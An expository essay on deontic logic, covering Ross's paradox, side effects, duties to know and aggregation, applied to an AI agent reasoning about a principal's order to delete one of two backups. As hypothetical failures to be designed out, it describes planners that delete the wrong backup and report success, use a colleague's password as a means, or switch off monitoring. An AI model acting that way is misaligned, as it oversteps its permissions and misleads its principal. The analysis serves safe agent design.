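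Whoever satisfies the first command also satisfies the second, and a defender can say that this is all the inference claims. But in his paper on imperatives, Hansen points out that the same standard would let us infer "you post the letter" from "Post the letter!", since whoever satisfies the command does post it. Nobody wants to infer from an order that someone has carried it out. To explain such disputes, Vranas (2011) distinguishes obeying a command from being bound by it. "Surrender!" is *obeyed* if you surrender, and *binding* if you have a reason to surrender. An argument can be valid in the sense that obeying its premises guarantees obeying its conclusion, even if its conclusion isn't binding whenever its premises are. Vranas also distinguishes two kinds of bindingness, each with its own standard of validity, and thinks that people's intuitions conflict largely because they waver between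 these two standards.

The later version of the paradox is about ought-statements. If *p* means "you post the letter" and *q* means "you burn it", then O*p* implies O(*p* ∨ *q*), as in line 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who burns the letter and claims to have done at least one thing right. Logicians disagree about how serious this is. Among the verdicts that Hansen collects, Føllesdal and Hilpinen find the theorem no more paradoxical than inferring "*p* or *q*" from *p*, and von Wright at first called it odd but later saw no paradox in it. Logicians have a strong motive to tolerate the theorem because, as Danielsson observes, little of von Wright's 1951 logic is left without inheritance.

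*A lewisian taxonomy for deontic logic* (Svoboda, 2018) analyses Ross's paradox using David Lewis's language game between a Master, a Slave and an onlooker called the Kibitzer. If the Master says "post the letter or burn it", he gives a new and more lenient order. If the Kibitzer says that the Slave ought to post the letter or burn it, he changes no orders, and his remark may well be true. O(*a* ∨ *b*) is a remark of the Kibitzer's kind. In a later book, *Directives and Norms* (1968), Ross holds that joining two directives with "or" is not equivalent to putting "or" inside one directive, which is the difference between O*a* ∨ O*b* and O(*a* ∨ *b*).

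### The defence that the derived obligation is only weaker

Much of the apparent paradox disappears if Oφ means that φ is *necessary* for satisfying all the demands in force. Hansen finds this reading in Kanger and, most clearly, in Alchourrón and Bulygin. If you cannot satisfy the demands without posting the letter, you cannot satisfy them while neither posting nor burning it. But a necessary condition need not be sufficient. Someone who burns the letter meets the necessary condition of posting or burning it, but still violates O*p*, which remains in force. An older reading, on which Oφ means that a sanction follows if φ is false, gives the same result. If you are penalized for not posting the letter, you are normally also penalized if you neither post nor burn it.

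This defence shows that the formula is true. It also works for the agent with the letter, which believes O*p* as well as O(*p* ∨ *q*) and so has a reason not to burn anything.

The usual answer to Ross, that the stronger obligation still holds, doesn't help the agent with the backups, because it doesn't know what the stronger obligation is. It believes neither O*a* nor O*b*. The most specific obligation it believes it has is to delete exactly one of the two. Its only safeguard is the belief that it has one of two particular duties, B(O*a* ∨ O*b*), which a program that lists obligations one by one cannot record.

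### The defence that it only sounds wrong

Other defenders of inheritance grant that "you ought to post the letter or burn it" sounds wrong but deny that it is false. Cariani (2013) rejects this defence in *‘Ought’ and Resolution Semantics*, but explains it by comparison with "everyone is Italian or French", which is odd to say if you know that everyone is Italian, but still true. As the philosopher Paul Grice observed, speakers normally make the most informative statement they can, so a listener takes a weak statement as a sign that the speaker could not make a stronger one.

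In *The best we can (expect to) get?*, von Fintel (2012) thinks that a good account has to explain more than the oddness. Someone who hears "you ought to post the letter or burn it" concludes that posting it and burning it are each permissible. This free choice inference makes the step from "post it" objectionable, since an instruction to post a letter gives nobody permission to burn it. Von Fintel considers the inference an implicature, which the listener works out from the speaker's choice of words. If burning were not permissible, the speaker could have said "you ought to post it".

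His best evidence comes from denials. "You don't have to wear a tie or a scarf" means that you don't have to wear either. If "you have to wear a tie or a scarf" also meant that you had a free choice between them, the denial could be true just because you have to wear a tie, but nobody understands it that way. Inheritance predicts the ordinary understanding, because if O*a* implies O(*a* ∨ *b*), then ¬O(*a* ∨ *b*) implies ¬O*a*. For the same reason, it makes no sense to tell a guest that they don't have to bring alcohol but do have to bring wine. Agents need this inference too. A principal who writes "you don't have to delete A or B after all" has released the agent from both deletions, and an agent without inheritance would need some other rule to conclude that it doesn't have to delete A.

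Cariani replies that free choice fails a test for implicatures. Nobody can sensibly doubt that everyone is Italian or French on the grounds that everyone is Italian. Yet Cariani finds it intelligible to doubt that Lynn ought to wear a tie or a scarf and to add that she ought to wear a scarf. He also describes a card player who says that the rules require following suit or playing the king of trumps. When told that the rules require following suit no matter what, the player can admit to having been wrong, though there should be nothing to take back if the original statement was true and merely misleading.

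Von Fintel answers that people retract misleading statements as well as false ones, and that "ought" behaves strangely under "doubt". "I doubt that you ought to go" usually means "I think you ought not to go". Cariani's contrast disappears with "have to", which does not have this quirk. One can't say that Lynn doesn't have to wear a tie or a scarf and then add that she has to wear a scarf. This is the strongest evidence on either side, and it favours inheritance. The exchange about the card player rests mostly on differing judgements about what sounds right. The wider dispute continues. *Deontic Modal Expressions* (Dowell 2025) reports that many authors think puzzles like Ross's require changes to the classical semantics. *Flexible Contextualism, Contrastivism, Inheritance, and Iffy ‘Ought’s* (Dowell and Bronfman) argues that rejecting inheritance is unnecessary and creates new puzzles for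 Cariani's own theory.

An agent's designer can leave much of this debate to the linguists. Both sides accept that an English speaker who hears "you ought to delete A or B" will normally think that either deletion is acceptable. That inference is not valid in the logic, because at *w*₂, O(*a* ∨ *b*) is true and P*a* is false. The mistake is to read the formula as if it were English, and it can easily occur in the agent's own reports. Von Fintel notes that the suggestion of free choice seems to survive even after "I believe that". An agent that tells its principal "I believe I ought to delete A or B" therefore suggests that it thinks it can choose. "You want one of these deleted and I don't know which" would be accurate and would also prompt the principal to reply.

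When the principal does offer a choice, the designer can write it out as O(*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ P*a* ∧ P*b*. This formula is true at *w*₃ and false at *w*₁ and *w*₂. Some theories make the two permissions part of what a disjunctive "ought" means. Von Fintel describes one such theory, by Aloni, and *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice* proposes a single solution for Ross's puzzle and free choice permission. Making free choice a general law causes formal problems, which writing out the permissions avoids.

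### True obligations and safe goals

The inference causes harm when a program treats the derived obligation as a complete description of its task. Suppose the program passes its obligations one at a time to a planner, which looks for the easiest way to make a given statement true. When the planner receives *a* ∨ *b*, it deletes backup B because B is smaller, checks that *a* ∨ *b* is now true, and reports success. If the principal meant A, the planner has deleted the wrong backup and no check has failed.

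Dowell distinguishes uses of "ought" that answer the question of what to do from uses that only rank states of affairs, such as "there ought to be less famine." In the possible-worlds semantics, O(*a* ∨ *b*) is closer to a ranking. It means that every ideal world contains one deletion or the other, but leaves open whether every world with a deletion is ideal. But the planner treats the formula as an answer to the question of what to do.

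An agent that has to satisfy its whole set of obligations does better with the letter. Burning the letter satisfies *p* ∨ *q* but not *p*, so the agent rejects it. For such an agent Ross's inference makes no difference at all, because any act that satisfies the original obligations also satisfies everything that follows from them. (This is not true of an agent that counts how many obligations it satisfies. Burning the letter satisfies "post it or burn it", "post it or burn something" and as many more as anyone cares to derive, so the count means nothing.)

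In the backup example, even checking every φ for which BOφ is true is not enough. All of these statements hold at *v*₂, where the agent deletes B and keeps A, so deleting B satisfies them all. The agent has to check its obligations separately at each world it considers possible. It ought to delete A and keep B at *w*₁, and to delete B and keep A at *w*₂, so deleting either backup breaks an obligation at one of these worlds.

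| What the agent checks an act against | Burning the letter | Deleting B when in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| One derived obligation | passes | passes |
| Every φ for which BOφ is true | fails | passes |
| All the obligations at each world it considers possible | fails | fails |

A formula φ is a *safe goal* if the agent can make φ true and every available way of doing so is permissible at every world the agent considers possible. This resembles what Cariani calls strong permissibility, which requires every relevant way of doing something to be acceptable, but it also takes the agent's beliefs into account. When the agent is in doubt, BO(*a* ∨ *b*) is true but *a* ∨ *b* is not a safe goal.

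Inheritance passes obligation from a statement to weaker ones. But a weaker statement can be made true in more ways, some of which may be impermissible, so even if the original statement was a safe goal, the weaker one may not be, although it is still obligatory. Safety passes in the opposite direction, from weaker statements to stronger ones. If φ is a safe goal, and ψ implies φ and is achievable, then ψ is a safe goal too, because every way of making ψ true also makes φ true.

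Many ordinary obligations are unsafe as goals even when they contain no "or". Cariani observes that you ought to feed your pets, although giving them poisoned food is one way to feed them. Hansen discusses Weinberger's example of someone who ought to keep the window closed and play the piano. It follows by inheritance that this person ought to play the piano, though playing it with the window open may be forbidden. Similarly, even an agent that is certain the principal means A can make *a* true by wiping the whole server, including B. Its safe goal is *a* ∧ ¬*b*. So blocking Ross's inference, as some of the alternative logics do, would not be enough to make a careless planner safe.

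### When one of the alternatives drops out

A derived obligation can also cause trouble after circumstances change. Persson, in *Alf Ross’ paradox*, discusses a principle that Danielsson uses: if you ought to do *a* or *b*, and you don't do *a*, you ought to do *b*. Together with inheritance, this implies that someone who ought to post a letter and fails to post it ought to burn it. Standard deontic logic does not contain the principle. At *w*₁, O(*a* ∨ *b*) is true and the agent has not deleted A, but O*b* is false. But a planner can behave as if the principle held. If it tries to delete A, finds the file locked and moves on to the next way of making *a* ∨ *b* true, it deletes B.

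Standard deontic logic does contain a similar principle. From O(*a* ∨ *b*) and O¬*a*, aggregation and inheritance give O*b*. This inference is often correct. In an example of Hare's that Hansen reports, an officer travelling to Edinburgh is ordered to go via Coldstream or Berwick, then ordered not to go via Coldstream, and so has to go via Berwick. Now suppose that the agent has stored O(*a* ∨ *b*), and the legal department forbids it to delete A. By the same steps, the agent ought to delete B. But the agent's order, unlike the officer's, contained no "or". The principal named one backup, and the legal department's ban is no evidence that it was B. If the principal meant A, the agent should now delete neither. The program should therefore not keep O(*a* ∨ *b*) as an independent fact. When circumstances change, it should work out its obligations again from the record of what the principal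 commanded.

When the agent does have grounds for O(*a* ∨ *b*), the formula usefully rules out the idea that an unclear instruction requires nothing, because leaving both backups in place fails to carry out the instruction whichever one the principal meant. But this also means that the permission test rejects every act open to the agent, including waiting. Waiting breaks an obligation at both worlds, while deleting A breaks one only at *w*₂, so counting violations makes guessing look better than asking. The count leaves out that the agent can make up for a delay but may be unable to restore a deleted backup. To take that difference into account, the agent has to compare how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

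## Means, side effects, conflicts and duties to know

Ross's inference relies only on logic, because anyone who posts a letter has posted it or burned it. An agent also reasons with conditionals that depend on facts. It may believe that deleting A will destroy an access log stored inside A, or that it can delete A only after switching off a lock. If obligation carried over from the antecedent of every such conditional to its consequent, an order to delete A would also oblige the agent to destroy the log.

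Under the standard rules it does not. Suppose the agent is now certain that the principal means A, so it considers only *w*₁ possible, and *v*₁ is the only ideal world there. Let *g* stand for "the access log is gone", and let *g* be false at *v*₁, where someone copied the log in time. Then:

- BO*a* is true, because *a* is true at *v*₁.
- B(*a* → *g*) is true, because the agent has deleted nothing at *w*₁, and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
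- BO*g* is false, because *g* is false at *v*₁.

The counterexample also works when the "if" part is true. If the agent has already deleted A at *w*₁ and lost the log, both parts of the conditional are true, so the conditional is true, and the other two verdicts stay the same. So BOφ and B(φ → ψ) do not together imply BOψ. The conditional concerns the worlds the agent considers possible, while the obligation concerns the ideal worlds, and nothing so far connects them.

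### Side effects that nobody can avoid

The result changes if the agent believes that the log cannot survive the deletion, whatever anyone does. Let □φ ("φ is unavoidable") be true at *w* when φ is true at every world that is still possible from *w*, and let ◇φ be true when φ is true at one or more of them. Suppose also that every ideal world is still possible, so that no obligation is out of reach. The proof then goes through:

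1. B□(φ → ψ) (the agent believes that the implication is unavoidable)
2. ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → O(φ → ψ) (every ideal world is still possible)
3. BO(φ → ψ) (lines 1 and 2, inheritance for B)
4. ⊢ O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ) (axiom K for O)
5. B(Oφ → Oψ) (lines 3 and 4, inheritance for B)
6. BOφ → BOψ (line 5, axiom K for B)

If φ is *a* and ψ is *g*, an agent that believes it ought to delete A also believes that the log ought to be gone.

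The assumption about ideal worlds is common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Kanger's definition of Oφ as "φ necessarily holds if all normative demands are met", together with the axiom that it is possible to meet them all. The definition yields □(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ), and the axiom adds Oφ → ◇φ, the principle that "ought" implies "can". But the definition also yields □φ → Oφ, so anything unavoidable is obligatory. If the agent believes that the disk holding B is failing and that nobody can save B, it must also believe that B ought to be lost, even if the principal has never mentioned B.

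A defender of O*g* can reply, as to Ross, that the formula means only that nobody can carry out the order without losing the log. That is true and worth telling the principal before deleting anything. The defence is fair, but *g* is not a safe goal, because a planner given it could erase the log and leave A in place.

If there is still time to copy the log, its loss is avoidable, so □(*a* → *g*) is false and BO*g* no longer follows. A program that stores "deleting A destroys the log" without recording whether anyone could prevent this treats an avoidable loss like an unavoidable one, and may never look for a way to copy the log.

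### Means that nobody may use

By the same six lines, if the agent ought to delete A and cannot do so without switching off the lock, then it ought to switch off the lock. This is Poincaré's inference from "open the door" to "unlock the door", and an agent that could not draw it would be of little use. But the logic treats switching off the lock and losing the log alike, because both happen at every possible world where the agent deletes A.

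The inference to means can also go wrong. In an example Hansen takes from the philosopher Philippa Foot, someone is commanded to support their aged parents, can do so only by robbing somebody, and therefore infers a command to rob somebody. An agent told to delete A faces the same problem when it can do so only with another employee's password.

In standard deontic logic the agent cannot keep both the duty to delete A and the ban on using the password, because the duty to delete A implies a duty to use the password, which axiom D excludes if the ban holds. The logic does not determine which of the two the agent should give up. Someone who reads O as "all things considered" will see nothing paradoxical in this, since an order that nobody can carry out without theft may well not be binding. But an agent that is more confident of its order than of the ban will reject the ban instead and conclude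 that it ought to commit the theft.

Hansen considers changing the factual premise to "this can only *legally* be brought about by doing that", so that robbery no longer counts as a means. Poincaré wanted the premise to be purely factual, and the amended one is not, but that matters little to an agent that already has a list of prohibitions. A more serious problem arises when there is no legal way to support the parents. "Every legal way of doing this involves ψ" is then true for any ψ, so the amended inference makes every ψ obligatory. The agent must therefore first check that a permitted way exists.

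### How logics of intention treat side effects

Researchers who model agents met this problem earlier, in the theory of intention. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled expects pain but does not intend it, so if the filling turns out to be painless, she does not go back to complain. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, claimed that agents in their logic need not intend all the foreseen side effects of what they intend.

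*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) gives the example of a patient who wants a tooth filled but does not want the pain that she believes must come with it. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. Each world in the paper's models is a tree whose branches are possible courses of events. One set of worlds represents the patient's beliefs and another represents her goals. Every belief world must contain a goal world as part of its tree, so she believes her goals are achievable. But there can be other goal worlds that are not part of any belief world, and the filling may be painless in one of these. The filling then occurs in all her goal worlds but the pain occurs in only some of them, so the filling is one of her goals and the pain is not.

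Researchers disagree about which of the two logics does better. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* finds that Rao and Georgeff's logic solves all the side-effect problems and that Cohen and Levesque's does not. But it also finds that Rao and Georgeff's logic captures only a weak form of the philosopher Michael Bratman's asymmetry thesis. This thesis holds that it is irrational to intend something you believe you will not do, but not irrational to intend something without believing that you will do it.

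Rao and Georgeff's method can also be applied to obligation. If we allow some ideal worlds to be impossible but require at least one to be possible, then "ought" still implies "can", but O*a* and □(*a* → *g*) no longer imply O*g*. The agent also loses the inference to the lock, which has the same form. The method does not block inferences to logical consequences. The patient still has the goal of having the tooth filled or the clinic burned down, because this is true in every world where she gets the filling.

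To keep the inference to means and drop the one to side effects, a logic needs something that distinguishes them, and causation is the obvious candidate. Yan and He (2025), in *A logic for instrumental obligation*, analyse sentences of the form "in order to achieve this goal, you ought to do that". Such a sentence is true under three conditions:

- The goal has not yet been reached.
- Doing the act would cause the goal to come about.
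- No other intervention that would cause the goal has a better outcome.

In their example, John's doctor has advised him to lose weight. Sport and pills would both work, but the pills have side effects, and the model gives avoiding those the highest priority. So in order to lose weight John ought to do more sport, and it is false that he ought to take the pills. Their definition also implies that John never ought to cause the side effects in order to lose weight, because causing them directly would not make him thinner. Likewise, erasing the log would not delete A.

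The lock is a harder case. Switching it off does not delete A either, so on this definition the agent ought to switch off the lock *and* delete A, but it does not follow that the agent ought to switch off the lock. The last condition also has a technical problem. As Yan and He define it, the rival interventions include setting the goal to "achieved", which no agent can do. That intervention would beat any means with a downside, even if that means were the only one available. A designer would have to restrict the comparison to acts that the agent can perform.

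With that restriction, a sole available means is automatically the best one, and in order to support your parents you ought to rob somebody. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the conclusion keeps its "in order to". Yan and He follow the philosopher Stephen Finlay, who observes that one can accept "in order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd" as a remark about what works. It gives no verdict on whether Max should evade arrest. An agent can store such remarks as planning knowledge without treating them as obligations. (Philosophers have not settled what to say about side effects in general. *Contrastive intentions* points out that it can seem wrong to describe someone as intending a side effect and yet acceptable to describe them as intending it rather than some alternative.)

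### Instructions that mention a wrong

Some instructions refer to something that should never have happened, such as "restore the files that were wrongly deleted". Let *f* stand for "the agent restores the files" and *d* for "someone wrongly deleted the files". If the obligation is written as O(*f* ∧ *d*), inheritance gives O*d*, so an agent that believes the first also believes that someone ought to have wrongly deleted the files. Arthur Prior published the original version of this puzzle, the Good Samaritan paradox, in 1958. In his version, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed, which seems to imply that Smith ought to have been robbed.

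The usual defence of inheritance is that the formula is wrong. Ruhr University Bochum's *The limitations of Standard Deontic Logic* explains that O should cover only the help, with the robbery stated outside its scope as a fact. The instruction about the files then becomes *d* ∧ O*f*, from which O*d* does not follow by inheritance. Others, including Castañeda and Tomberlin, also think inheritance is not at fault, but regard the puzzle as one about conditional obligation, "if someone has been robbed, help him".

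Changing the scope works for Smith, because Jones could help him even if nobody had robbed him. It works less well for the files, because nobody can restore a file that was never missing. So *f* implies that the files went missing, and O*f* implies that they ought to have gone missing. James Forrester found the classic case of this problem in 1984. In it, you ought not to kill, but if you do kill, you ought to kill gently. If you do kill, then, you ought to kill gently, and since killing gently is killing, inheritance implies that you ought to kill, which contradicts the ban. An agent that had deleted a backup would have the same trouble with the rules "do not delete backups" and "if you delete one, delete it reversibly".

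It often helps to describe the state the principal wants rather than the act that produces it. "The files are on the server" and "a recovery copy exists" can both be true without any deletion, so an obligation to bring about either state does not imply that the files ought to have been deleted. Writing formulas this way takes care and is not always possible. Forrester, for example, chose the adverb "gently" because it cannot be separated from the killing it describes.

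Another problem remains under any rewording. By the time the instruction arrives, the deletion has happened and nobody can change that. So □*d* is true, and if every ideal world is still possible, O*d* follows from □φ → Oφ without any instruction. The agent also has to deny that the deletion ought not to have happened, since O¬*d* would conflict with O*d*. On this reading, O covers only what should happen from now on. That is what an agent needs for choosing its next act, but it is useless for an incident report, which has to record that someone did wrong. The two tasks need different ideal worlds. For choosing the next act, a program can ignore obligations whose content is already settled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the operator □ for this filter. The filter removes O*d* but not O*g*, because the agent can still save the log by leaving A alone.

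### Duties to know

A principal may also want an agent to know things. In 1967 Lennart Åqvist showed that standard deontic logic mishandles duties to know. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation*, a bank guard ought to know that someone is robbing the bank, and the logic then implies that someone ought to be robbing it.

For an agent that watches over the backups, let *e* stand for "an intruder is deleting files" and let Kφ mean "the agent knows φ". The proof is short:

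1. ⊢ K*e* → *e* (whatever the agent knows is true)
2. ⊢ OK*e* → O*e* (line 1, inheritance for O)
3. ⊢ BOK*e* → BO*e* (line 2, inheritance for B)

The intruder cannot be moved out of the scope of O, as Smith's robbery can, because the duty is to know about the intruder. O therefore has to cover K, and K has to cover *e*.

Line 1 is axiom T, which holds for knowledge but not for belief, so the proof fails if B replaces K. A countermodel needs only one ideal world, in which no intruder is deleting files but the agent believes that one is. OB*e* is then true and O*e* is false. The replacement is still a poor remedy, because if OB*e* holds and there ought to be no intruder, the agent falsely believes in every ideal world that an intruder is deleting files.

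Nobody wants that, and most designers would add that the agent's beliefs ought to be correct. But O(B*e* → *e*) and OB*e* imply O*e* by axiom K, so the paradox returns. The derivation assumes only that the agent's beliefs are correct at the ideal worlds, so they may still be wrong at the actual one. The four-world backup model makes this assumption, since the agent at *v*₁ and *v*₂ knows what it is doing.

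A better solution changes what the agent ought to know. A principal who says "know about any intruder" wants the agent to know *whether* there is one, which is O(K*e* ∨ K¬*e*). By axiom T and inheritance, this implies only O(*e* ∨ ¬*e*), which is already a theorem of standard deontic logic. The ideal world can be one where there is no intruder and the agent knows it. The duty still applies during a break-in. The agent cannot then know that there is no intruder, because there is one, so it violates its duty if it fails to notice the break-in.

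"Believe whether" is weaker than "know whether". An agent that wrongly believes there is no intruder still satisfies O(B*e* ∨ B¬*e*). If the duty is stated in terms of belief instead of knowledge, it has to be O((*e* → B*e*) ∧ (¬*e* → B¬*e*)), which requires the agent to believe there is an intruder if there is one, and to believe there is no intruder if there is none.

Line 1 also has a less familiar consequence. Nothing false is known, so ¬*e* implies ¬K*e*, and by inheritance O¬*e* implies O¬K*e*. If there ought to be no intruder deleting files, then it ought to be that the agent does not know of one. In an ideal world there would be no such intruder to know of, but a planner given ¬K*e* as a goal could achieve it by switching off the monitoring.

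There are also genuine duties not to know, such as when an agent must not find out what is in a confidential file. Yini Huang formalises "ought not to know" in *Logics for AI and Law* (2023), edited by Bentzen, Liao and colleagues, and argues that a purely epistemological reading of "ought to know" overlooks the deontic questions that knowledge and belief raise. A confidentiality duty normally forbids knowing whether something is the case, O(¬K*e* ∧ ¬K¬*e*). This does not follow from O¬*e*, so the two kinds of "ought not to know" are easy to tell apart in the formulas.

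### Contradictory orders

Side effects, past wrongs and duties to know all cause trouble through inheritance. Contradictory orders bring in axiom D and aggregation. They are easiest to study by treating BO, "the agent believes that it ought to be that", as a single operator. If B and O are both normal, so is BO:

- **Inheritance.** If ⊢ φ → ψ, then ⊢ Oφ → Oψ by inheritance for O, and so ⊢ BOφ → BOψ by inheritance for B.
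- **Aggregation.** From BOφ and BOψ, aggregation for B gives B(Oφ ∧ Oψ). Aggregation for O makes (Oφ ∧ Oψ) → O(φ ∧ ψ) a theorem, so inheritance for B gives BO(φ ∧ ψ).
- **Necessitation.** If ⊢ φ, then ⊢ Oφ, and so ⊢ BOφ.

BOφ is true at *w* exactly when φ is true at every world reachable from *w* by a belief arrow followed by an ideal arrow. These two-step paths behave like the arrows of a single operator.

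BO also obeys axiom D. If BOφ and BO¬φ were both true, the agent would believe Oφ ∧ O¬φ, by aggregation for B. Axiom D for O makes that conjunction contradictory, and axiom D for B rules out contradictory beliefs. So no agent in these models can believe that it has a binding obligation to bring about φ and another to bring about ¬φ.

Principals do contradict themselves, though. Suppose the agent has two messages from the same principal, "delete A" and "keep A", and no indication that either replaces the other. The bridge principle turns the two commands into O*a* and O¬*a*, which cannot both hold, so the agent has to conclude ¬*t*, that the principal has no authority over the backups. A single mistaken message is enough to cause this. The bridge principle then no longer supports the principal's other orders about the backups, such as the order to report deletions.

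The standard defence is that O covers only what ought to be the case all things considered, while each message creates a prima facie obligation, which holds unless something more important overrides it. On this view, the bridge should not turn each message directly into an O-formula. This defence is convincing when one order clearly outranks the other, but less helpful when neither does, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of someone who has promised Jones to meet him and promised Smith not to meet Jones. An agent with two orders of equal rank can believe O*a* ∨ O¬*a*, that one of them is binding, if it thinks the principal has a settled wish. If the principal has none, there may be no fact for the agent to be unsure about.

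Orders can also conflict because of facts. "Keep both backups" and "free half the disk by noon" are logically compatible, and an agent can accept both until it learns that the disk holds nothing except the backups. Aggregation derives O(φ ∧ ψ) from Oφ and Oψ, and the principle that "ought" implies "can" then gives ◇(φ ∧ ψ). If the agent then believes ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ), its beliefs are inconsistent, and it has to give up an obligation because of a fact about disk space.

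If a logic only drops axiom D for O to let obligations conflict, O*a* and O¬*a* give O(*a* ∧ ¬*a*) by aggregation, and inheritance then gives Oφ for every φ, which logicians call deontic explosion. Two contradictory messages about A would oblige the agent to delete B. To permit conflicts without this result, a logic must weaken aggregation, inheritance or the underlying propositional logic. Critics have attacked aggregation most directly.

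### Whether obligations add up

Weakening aggregation can block inferences the agent needs, even where there is no conflict. Suppose the principal orders the agent to delete backup A, and a standing policy requires it to report any backup it deletes. The agent should infer from O*a* and O(*a* → *r*) that it ought to report, O*r*. This inference relies on axiom K, which is equivalent to aggregation given inheritance. Without aggregation, the agent could not combine an instruction from one source with a rule from another, which is its main use for a logic of obligation.

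Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, defends aggregation for obligations, the principle that if φ and ψ are consistent, "ought φ" and "ought ψ" entail "ought φ and ψ". He rejects aggregation for expectations, which English also expresses with "ought" and "should". In his counterexample, 26 people work in an office and each is off sick about once a month. Alice should be in today, Bob should be in today, and so on down to Zadie. But it is not true that everyone should be in today, because on most days someone is ill.

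He argues that such examples do not arise with obligations. If you ought to help Alice and ought to help Billy, it is hard to deny that you ought to help both. People also use the rule in reverse. Someone with a headache who is told that it is unsafe to take two painkillers together infers that there is at most one that she should take.

Frank Jackson's 1985 example is the best-known challenge. Attila and Genghis are driving their chariots at each other. If exactly one of them swerves, there is no collision, and if both swerve, the collision is worse than if neither does. Each is too proud to swerve. According to Jackson, Attila ought to swerve and Genghis ought to swerve, but it is not the case that they ought to both swerve. Boylan answers that the example changes the meaning of "ought" between the two premises, since the first is about what Attila should do and the second is about what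 Genghis should do. If "ought" keeps one meaning, whether that is what a particular one of the men should bring about or what would be best overall, the premises are not both true.

He gives a similar reply to the case of a traveller with a twelve-hour layover in Paris, whose friend says that he should see the Centre Pompidou, the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but really shouldn't see them all. The three recommendations are prima facie and the warning is all-things-considered. The traveller can sensibly ask which ones he should actually see, which would be pointless if the friend had already told him. A shift of this kind doesn't explain the office example, since even after admitting that someone will be away, one would not say "it's not true that Alice should be in".

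Boylan's replies are persuasive about these cases, and they also bear on how to design an agent. A system with several agents needs a separate O for each, since the chariot case shows the problem with using one operator for two drivers. Raw instructions, like the friend's recommendations, belong under C, not O.

Even with his restriction to consistent statements, a conflict can still produce unrelated duties. From O*a*, inheritance gives O(*a* ∨ *b*). Because *a* ∨ *b* is consistent with ¬*a*, the restricted rule combines O(*a* ∨ *b*) with O¬*a* to give O((*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ ¬*a*), and inheritance then gives O*b*. So the agent with contradictory orders about A again ought to delete B. Boylan's own theory avoids this by presupposing that the best answers to the question at hand do not conflict, which excludes conflicts without resolving them. He adds a principle for ties, under which you ought to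 take one of several incompatible, equally good options, but there is no particular one you ought to take. For "delete A" and "keep A", this yields only the duty to delete A or not delete it.

Even if obligations aggregate, an agent's beliefs about them may not, because aggregation for BO also requires aggregation for B. The office case has the same structure as the preface paradox, in which an author believes each statement in a book but also believes that the book contains a mistake. If an agent has 26 instructions in place of the 26 workers, and an independent 95 percent chance of having understood each one correctly, the probability that it has understood all of them is about 26 percent. An agent that believes anything it considers 95 percent likely would believe that it has each of the 26 obligations and, by aggregation, that it has all of them, although it has probably misunderstood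 at least one instruction.

| Principle | Unwanted result | Extra assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom K for O, inheritance and axiom K for B | The access log ought to be gone; the agent ought to use a colleague's password | Every ideal world is still possible, and the agent believes that it cannot delete A otherwise |
| □φ → Oφ | A past wrong, or a loss that nobody can prevent, ought to happen | Every ideal world is still possible |
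| Inheritance for O | Someone ought to have deleted the files | The content of the obligation implies the deletion |
| Inheritance for O | An intruder ought to be deleting files | The agent ought to know that an intruder is doing so, and knowledge implies truth; for belief, that the agent's beliefs ought to be correct |
| Inheritance for O | The agent ought not to know of an intruder | There ought to be no intruder, and knowledge implies truth |
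| Axiom D for O | A principal who gives contradictory orders has no authority | The bridge from commands to obligations has no exceptions |
| Aggregation and inheritance for O | Contradictory orders about A oblige the agent to delete B | Axiom D for O no longer holds |
| Aggregation for B and O | The agent believes that it ought to carry out a long list of instructions, one of which it has probably misread | Belief requires only high probability |

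## Changing the rules for obligation

Inheritance for O lies behind most of the unwanted conclusions, from Ross's letter to the intruder who ought to be deleting files. An obvious repair is to drop inheritance and keep only the instances an agent needs. The most useful of these is *simplification*, the step from O(φ ∧ ψ) to Oφ and to Oψ. If the agent ought to delete A and B, it ought to delete A. But simplification brings Ross's inference back if equivalent statements remain interchangeable. φ is equivalent to φ ∧ (φ ∨ ψ), because "φ or ψ" is true whenever φ is, and so:

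1. ⊢ Oφ → O(φ ∧ (φ ∨ ψ)) (replacement of equivalents)
2. ⊢ O(φ ∧ (φ ∨ ψ)) → O(φ ∨ ψ) (simplification)
3. ⊢ Oφ → O(φ ∨ ψ) (lines 1 and 2)

The same steps restore inheritance in full. If φ logically implies χ, then φ is equivalent to φ ∧ χ, so replacement of equivalents takes us from Oφ to O(φ ∧ χ), and simplification then gives Oχ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives both rules as corollaries of inheritance, so together they are exactly as strong as inheritance. Anyone who rejects Ross's inference has to give up at least one of the two rules.

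Every such repair also blocks the contrapositive of Ross's inference, the step from ¬O(*a* ∨ *b*) to ¬O*a*. The agent therefore needs a separate rule for releases such as "you don't have to delete A or B after all".

### Listing what is obligatory

The simplest repair is to give O the same neighbourhood semantics as the command operator C, so that Oφ is true at *w* if and only if the set of φ-worlds is on the list of obligatory propositions for *w*. Replacement of equivalents still holds, but the other closure rules hold only if the designer imposes a condition on the lists:

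- For aggregation, if two sets are on the list, so is their overlap.
- For inheritance, if a set is on the list, so is every larger set.
- For necessitation, the set of all worlds is on the list.
- For axiom D, no list contains both a set and its complement.

Without the inheritance condition, Ross's inference fails, as do the inferences to the lost access log and to the intruder. Contradictory orders also lead to fewer unwanted conclusions. If the list contains both "delete A" and "keep A", even aggregation adds only the impossible proposition, and nothing follows about B.

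The agent loses simplification, the rule that derives O*q* from O(*p* ∧ *q*). Given an order to delete A and a policy of reporting the deletion, it can still derive O(*a* ∧ *r*) by aggregation, because *a* ∧ (*a* → *r*) is equivalent to *a* ∧ *r*. But it can't then derive O*r*, the obligation to report. It also can't infer from an obligation to open something that it ought to unlock it.

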